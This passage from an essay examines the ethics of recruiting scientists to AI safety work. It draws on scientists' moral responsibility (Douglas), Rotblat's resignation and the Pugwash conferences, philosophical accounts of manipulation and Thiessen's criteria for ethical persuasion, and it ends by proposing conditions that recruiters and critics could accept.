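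Shaming makes it harder for the student to refuse without giving her any better reason to agree. One way to tell it from legitimate urgency is to ask whether she would give the same answer if nobody would ever find out. The possibility of extinction would still matter to her, but she would have no disapproval to fear. Even a disappointed look may be enough to shame her if it comes from the person who writes her references.

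### What scientists owe other people

Urging scientists on moral grounds makes sense only if they have some responsibility for what comes of their work. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Harvard, thought in 1947 that society should free them from that responsibility because the knowledge they produce is so valuable. The philosopher Douglas (2003) disagrees in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*.

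Douglas starts from duties that everyone has. People who burn brush in a dry summer without thinking about how to control the fire are negligent. If they know the fire may spread and light it anyway, they are reckless. Either way, they are to blame for the neighbour's losses. A job can relieve someone of an ordinary duty only if somebody else takes it over. Defence lawyers may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because the courts give others the task of uncovering them. Nobody has the equivalent task in science. An outsider who took it on would have to follow each project at every stage and have the power to change it, which would destroy the independence that scientists want to protect.

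Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, took this duty seriously in at least one respect. Before the first test, they worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe investigated and found this was impossible. Douglas points out that it is hard to see who else could have thought of the question and answered it.

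Scientists should foresee what a reasonable person in their position would have thought about. Douglas thinks this is usually easy to establish, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work with each other. It was harder in machine learning, where many researchers had never encountered the main arguments about catastrophe. Telling a researcher about those arguments therefore slightly changes their moral position, because they can no longer excuse themselves by saying they didn't know.

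Douglas thinks the vast majority of research should continue, though scientists may have to do some of it differently. This is a milder conclusion than many recruiters would want. Her later work *The moral terrain of science* (Douglas, 2014) separates minimum demands from ideals, and the responsibilities of individuals from those of the scientific community. A recruiter could use the first distinction. It is reasonable to expect every machine learning researcher to think about where their work might lead. Giving up a career is more like an ideal for most of them, and a recruiter who demands it as a minimum has to show that the culpability claim is true of that particular person.

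Scientists also have competing duties. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, observes that they are expected to produce knowledge and to serve society but have no guidance about which to put first. A recruiter who tells them that preventing extinction comes before everything else may be right, but has to argue for it because their profession hasn't settled which duties come first.

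### The duty to say what is at stake

If a neighbour smelled gas in your kitchen and talked only about how interesting old boilers are, you would be furious when you found out, even if everything they said was true. A recruiter who expects AI to kill people but mentions only fascinating technical puzzles is in a similar position. Listeners treat a speaker's tone as evidence, so they will conclude from a relaxed chat about puzzles that the speaker is not very worried.

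Leaving out the danger also deprives researchers of information they need to make their decision. An interesting problem is a reason to spend a summer on it, but hardly a reason to leave a well-paid job or abandon three years of work towards a doctorate. A serious danger to everyone might justify those sacrifices.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, thought scientists should speak to each other in moral terms. In *The social conscience of scientists* (1999), he calls an amoral attitude to research immoral because it avoids responsibility for the likely consequences. He quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who expected scientists to care what became of their discoveries as parents care what becomes of their children. Atiyah added that scientists understand the technical problems better than politicians do and can warn of dangers early. On this view, a recruiter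 who appeals to a researcher's conscience treats the researcher as someone whose help is hard to replace.

### How Rotblat recruited

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. *Joseph Rotblat*, a short biography from Pugwash, the organisation he later helped to found, calls him the only scientist to resign from the project on moral grounds.

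Other scientists had also joined because of Germany. *Rotblat Account* reports that the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or because they feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these scientists the minority with a social conscience, and thought the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

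His own resignation had little chance of changing their minds. An intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of spying, then admitted it was worthless but forbade him to discuss his reasons for resigning. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had talked with colleagues before he announced he was leaving, but afterwards he could not tell them that he was doing so on principle.

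Rotblat got another chance in 1955, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a statement warning that nuclear war could end the human race. Albert Einstein signed it a few days before he died. Bridgman, who eight years earlier had wanted to free scientists from such concerns, signed it too. The statement called for a conference of scientists, which Rotblat helped organise and which met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957.

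Recruiting for the conference was difficult. Nickerson (2013) reports in *Taking a Stand* that the organisers sent 64 invitations, 30 scientists accepted and 22 came. Many of the others had previous engagements. Some suspected a hidden political motive, and a few said that scientists had no business meddling in such matters.

Several scientists who refused to sign Russell's statement had good reasons. Niels Bohr asked what new information it could contain, since the danger was already common knowledge. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha was helping to collect data on the effects of nuclear weapons and did not want to commit himself before the results were in. Lord Adrian was helping bodies that studied the risks of bomb tests and wanted to remain an impartial adviser. A recruiter who treated these refusals as cowardice would have been unfair.

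Russell put some pressure on Alexander Haddow, a British professor, by telling him he would be sorry if he did not sign. Haddow still refused. After the statement appeared, he wrote to congratulate Russell, admitted that Russell had been right in many ways and wondered whether he himself had failed in his duty. He appears in a photograph of the 1962 Pugwash conference that accompanies Rotblat's 1999 article. Russell's remark might have intimidated a student, but Haddow was an established scientist who could safely refuse, which may be why it did no lasting harm to their relations.

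Participants in the conference represented only themselves, and the organisers kept reporters out so that people could speak freely. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, Rotblat attributes much of the conference's success to trust between scientists who already knew each other's research. He also describes protecting that trust in 1960, when the Soviet government wanted Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. He opposed the idea because the congress was plainly propaganda, and the Soviet scientist who had presented the request thanked him privately afterwards.

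Money caused Pugwash some of the same trouble it caused AI safety groups. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist with controversial views on the Cold War, paid for the first conference, including the guests' travel. According to *Patronage Impossible*, a history of his relationship with Pugwash, three organisers published a letter in 1960 in which they listed the meetings Eaton had funded and explained that he had not controlled the content. The history adds that they would no longer accept his support and would invite him only as a guest.

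The Pugwash conferences show that an openly moral appeal can recruit scientists, but the organisers had advantages that AI safety recruiters lack. Hiroshima had already shown what nuclear weapons do, so nobody had to accept a forecast about a machine that did not exist. The organisers also invited eminent guests and asked them only for a signature or a few days.

In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) repeated Bethe's call for all scientists to stop developing weapons of mass destruction, and described the part a few had played in the arms race as "disgraceful". He used that word only for those who had fuelled the race, and asked everyone else to think about the effects of their work. He suggested a voluntary oath for young scientists. He also urged them to spend at least 10% of their time, or about half a day a week, thinking about matters outside their field, which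 a doctoral student could do without giving up a thesis.

### How pressure gets around judgement

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main ideas, all useful for judging recruiters: influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, trickery that leads them into a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure that stops short of force.

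A recruiter can bypass students' reasoning, for example by arranging a weekend so that they feel they belong before anyone has examined the arguments. Strong emotion alone does not bypass reasoning. Most people would not call a graphic warning about smoking manipulative, even if it tells smokers nothing new. By the same standard, a recruiter may describe extinction vividly, as long as the description matches what the recruiter believes.

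Exaggeration is a form of trickery. A recruiter who puts the risk at 10% but says that AI will kill everyone overstates it tenfold. A student might sensibly abandon a doctorate to help prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise certain, but finish it first if the chance were 10%. Experts' estimates range from almost zero to 99%, so a recruiter who speaks as if the matter were settled also hides a disagreement that the student would want to know about.

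On one version of the trickery account, a guilt trip is manipulative because it makes people feel guiltier than they should. The encyclopedia's entry allows that inducing guilt may not be manipulation when the other person is planning something seriously immoral. This is the best defence of Geoffrey Miller's proposal to stigmatise AI developers, but it works only if they are doing something seriously immoral, which most of them deny. Recruiters who are already sure that developers are acting immorally will always find shaming justified, so researchers who think they are doing nothing wrong have no reason to accept a rule that lets the recruiter decide.

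Some philosophers illustrate pressure with a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is a good idea, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The philosophers call this manipulation because the patient could refuse but would find it awkward and difficult.

Doctoral students are in much the same position with an adviser who controls their funding. A student who joins a safety project to please an adviser, or avoids safety because the adviser laughs at it, has not made a free decision about AI risk. The second case was probably more common when AI safety had a poor reputation. Recruiters exploit this dependence, though they did not create it, if they persuade an adviser to do the asking or offer a grant to a student who cannot afford to decline.

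### Thiessen's criteria and three approaches

Thiessen set out 15 criteria for ethical evangelism in a 2011 book. He wants evangelism to continue, so the criteria are not a pretext for banning it. The following criteria matter most for recruiting scientists.

| Criterion | What Thiessen rules out |
|---|---|
| Dignity | Treating a person as a pawn in an organisation's programme |
| Psychological coercion | Intense, repeated or heavily programmed approaches; exploiting vulnerable people; excessive appeals to fear |
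| Social coercion | Exploiting a difference in power |
| Inducement | Enticing people with money, gifts or privileges |
| Rationality | Trying to avoid the listener's reason entirely |
| Truthfulness | Lies, hidden agendas and hidden identities |
| Humility | Arrogance, condescension and dogmatism |
| Motivation | Recruiting mainly for personal reward or the growth of one's own group |
| Golden Rule | Denying other people the same right to persuade |

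In the first case, a tenured professor tells a tenured colleague over coffee that his research is dangerous, explains why and asks him to stop. He may find this unpleasant, but he can ask for her evidence, argue back or change the subject. Her request satisfies the criteria as long as she listens to his reply. Under the Golden Rule criterion, he is equally free to tell her that she is wasting her talent on science fiction. If she brings it up at every lunch for a year, she is making the kind of repeated approach that Thiessen condemns.

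The case also changes if the colleague is up for tenure and she has a vote. The same words could then sound like a threat, even if she does not mean them as one. She could wait until after the vote, or leave the conversation to someone with no power over him.

In the second case, a paid organiser befriends a first-year student and invites her to dinner, a reading group and then a retreat. She is eighteen and wants friends, and the organiser's job is to make the group grow. Thiessen (2006), in *The problems and possibilities of defining precise criteria*, discusses the religious equivalent, "friendship evangelism", in which church members befriend people to bring them to church. A former missionary worried that the friendship could become bait. Thiessen admits it is hard to tell when this has happened, because people always get something out of their friends. It is wrong to treat someone only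 as a means to an end. A fair sign is whether the organiser stays friendly after she decides AI safety is not for her.

Read strictly, the inducement criterion would forbid the free dinner and most of what student societies do. But Thiessen also says that recruiters must take more care with people in greater need. A slice of pizza is unlikely to change anyone's view of extinction, but a summer stipend could change the view of a student who has no other way to pay her rent.

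Treating the student as helpless would be wrong. Thiessen warns against exaggerating how easily adults lose the ability to choose, and cites a study of the Unification Church in which a third of those who joined had left after four months. An organiser can explain the danger to a first-year student and invite her to learn more. Asking her in her first term to plan her whole career around it is much harder to justify, because she has had no time to find out what else she might want to do.

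In the third case, an email invites students to a talk about AI but doesn't name the sender's movement. Thiessen gives a much worse example of a hidden identity, the Unification Church, which after 1971 recruited Americans through front organisations and defended the practice as "heavenly deception". An email that is openly about human extinction, like the one at Stanford, has no hidden agenda of that kind.

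Leaving out a fact because readers would care about it still misleads them. The founder of the Stanford group wanted to reach students who had avoided the effective altruism club, so he had reason to think the connection mattered to some of them. One more sentence saying who had started the group and who paid for it would have solved the problem, though he would have lost a few replies.

Thiessen himself warns that criteria like these are vague. Nobody can say exactly how many invitations make an approach too intense. He suggests treating persuasion as a continuum, with clearly acceptable methods at one end and clearly wrong ones at the other, and judging the methods in between case by case. The professor with no power over her colleague is near the acceptable end. The organiser is somewhere in the middle, and could end up close to either end depending on what happens after the dinner.

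### Recruits who want approval

Recruiters who rely on social pressure may also get recruits who cope badly with changes of plan. A writer in an online discussion illustrated this with an imaginary conversation. Someone hears from a friend about the wonders of superintelligence and struggles to become an AI researcher. The friend then tells him that capabilities research does harm, so he makes great personal sacrifices to switch to safety. Next, the friend says that the problem he now works on is too easy for other people to recognise. He switches again, and somebody promptly makes the new problem easy to recognise too.

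The writer thought such recruits were partly trying to do whatever the AI safety community approved of, and were overriding their other motives to do it. Every change in the community's advice then feels to them like another defeat. People who just wanted to reduce the danger would be more likely to thank the friend for the correction. Another participant doubted that moving from capabilities to safety was such a sacrifice, since it mostly meant lower pay. That may be true of a rich engineer, but a fourth-year doctoral student has more to lose.

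The recommended career has changed. 80,000 Hours once recommended lab jobs to some of its readers, but Bengio has since told researchers who put safety first to leave. Someone who took a lab job because respected people recommended it has lost much of the reason for being there, while someone who took it to test models for deception can ask whether the testing is still worth doing.

Other people think strong moral motives keep researchers going through difficult work, and Rotblat is a good example. After leaving the bomb project, he moved his research into medical physics to benefit people, and he was still writing about the abolition of war in 2001, more than 56 years after he resigned. He is only one case, though, and researchers who burn out after three years seldom write about it, so examples like his are easier to find.

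Rotblat's life also fits the argument about approval. He left Los Alamos without encouragement from a movement, and the authorities treated him as a possible spy. His moral motive did not depend on other people's approval. Recruiters can therefore appeal to conscience without expecting the resulting commitment to be fragile, provided the recruit has had the chance to disagree. However, they cannot easily tell moral conviction from a desire for approval, and perhaps the recruit cannot either.

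The writer who described the problem wanted the community to cultivate good character, emotional health and a love of fundamental knowledge instead. The writer thought people with those traits would usually do good, even if they had missed an important argument about AI. For example, a researcher at OpenAI with enough integrity might have exposed the company's non-disparagement agreements without caring about AI safety. Los Alamos is evidence against relying on these traits alone, and suggests that good people may still need someone to ask them an uncomfortable question at the right time. By Rotblat's account, some of the people who stayed had a conscience but put off the moral question until after the test.

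### Is it honest to begin with a technical problem?

Recruiters who follow Hobbhahn's advice to explain rather than convince, and to open with technical problems, avoid most of the dangers of pressure. They also respect researchers' expertise by letting them judge for themselves whether a problem is real. But they would be concealing their motive if they hoped to lead researchers into careers the researchers would have refused had they known the purpose.

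A recruiter has to open with some topic, but may not choose it in order to avoid an objection. Doctors also have to choose how to describe an operation, and patients seem more likely to choose one described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded subway car to show that having to influence people in some way doesn't justify every way of doing it. Jones is bound to bump into the other passengers, but that does not entitle him to push a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

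The recruiter's reason for the order therefore matters. Starting with a technical problem is ordinary good teaching when the recruiter does it to make the larger argument easier to follow, but it is closer to a trick when the reason is that the listener would walk out on hearing the word "extinction." Listeners cannot see the recruiter's reason, so a more practical test is whether they hear about the danger before they give up anything important. Hobbhahn passes because his poster mentioned catastrophe and he discussed extinction in the same conversation. A course would fail if it first mentioned extinction after its students had turned down other summer jobs.

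Recruiters don't need to disclose as much when their request is small. Hendrycks's 2021 survey left out a full discussion of existential risk, but a reader who went on to make image classifiers more reliable would still have gotten the worthwhile problem the paper promised. The omission would have been much more serious in an invitation to devote one's life to the cause.

Safety researchers at frontier labs find it particularly hard to speak candidly. In an online debate, one participant wanted those who thought the race to superintelligence was insane to say so in interviews, in a friendly aside before or after the technical discussion. A lab researcher replied that the company would probably stop approving interviews with anyone who did this, and that audiences should assume people who represent large companies are holding something back. A nineteen-year-old looking for career advice may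 not know to assume this, though a journalist might. Lab employees who cannot speak freely could at least tell the student that they have to avoid some subjects.

### Conditions that recruiters and critics could accept

Recruiters who take the danger seriously and critics who dislike preaching could probably agree on these conditions:

1. Recruiters say who they are, who pays them and what they hope the listener will do, before asking for more than an evening.
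2. They describe the danger as they actually see it, including how unsure they are and that some experts disagree.
3. They answer objections, or admit that they cannot.
4. Nobody asks a person to change careers while deciding on that person's degree, job or funding.
5. Grants and jobs go to people who can do the work, whether or not they expect a catastrophe.
6. Recruiters accept a refusal, remain civil and do not keep asking.

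Under these conditions, recruiters would lose some recruits, such as the student who would have joined if nobody had mentioned effective altruism. Critics could also no longer call it preaching when a colleague tells them once, with reasons, that their work may help to kill people.

They would still disagree about shame. Many people who reject shaming students would accept shaming a chief executive who publicly describes the danger and carries on, because that person has plenty of power and cannot claim ignorance. Others would object that stigma spreads from executives to everyone who works for them, as Miller intended, and that blame tends to produce resentment rather than change.

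The fifth condition might not hold in every case. A funder can reasonably want the head of a project on extinction to believe that extinction is possible. Critics who think the field already has too few sceptics would answer that a good researcher who doubts the danger is the right person to hire.

Critics and recruiters would find it hardest to agree on how long people should have to decide. A critic might want a student to wait six months after a retreat before deciding whether to leave university, so that she can go home, hear the best objections and talk to people who have nothing to gain from her choice. For a recruiter who expects AGI within two years, that wait would take up a quarter of the remaining time.
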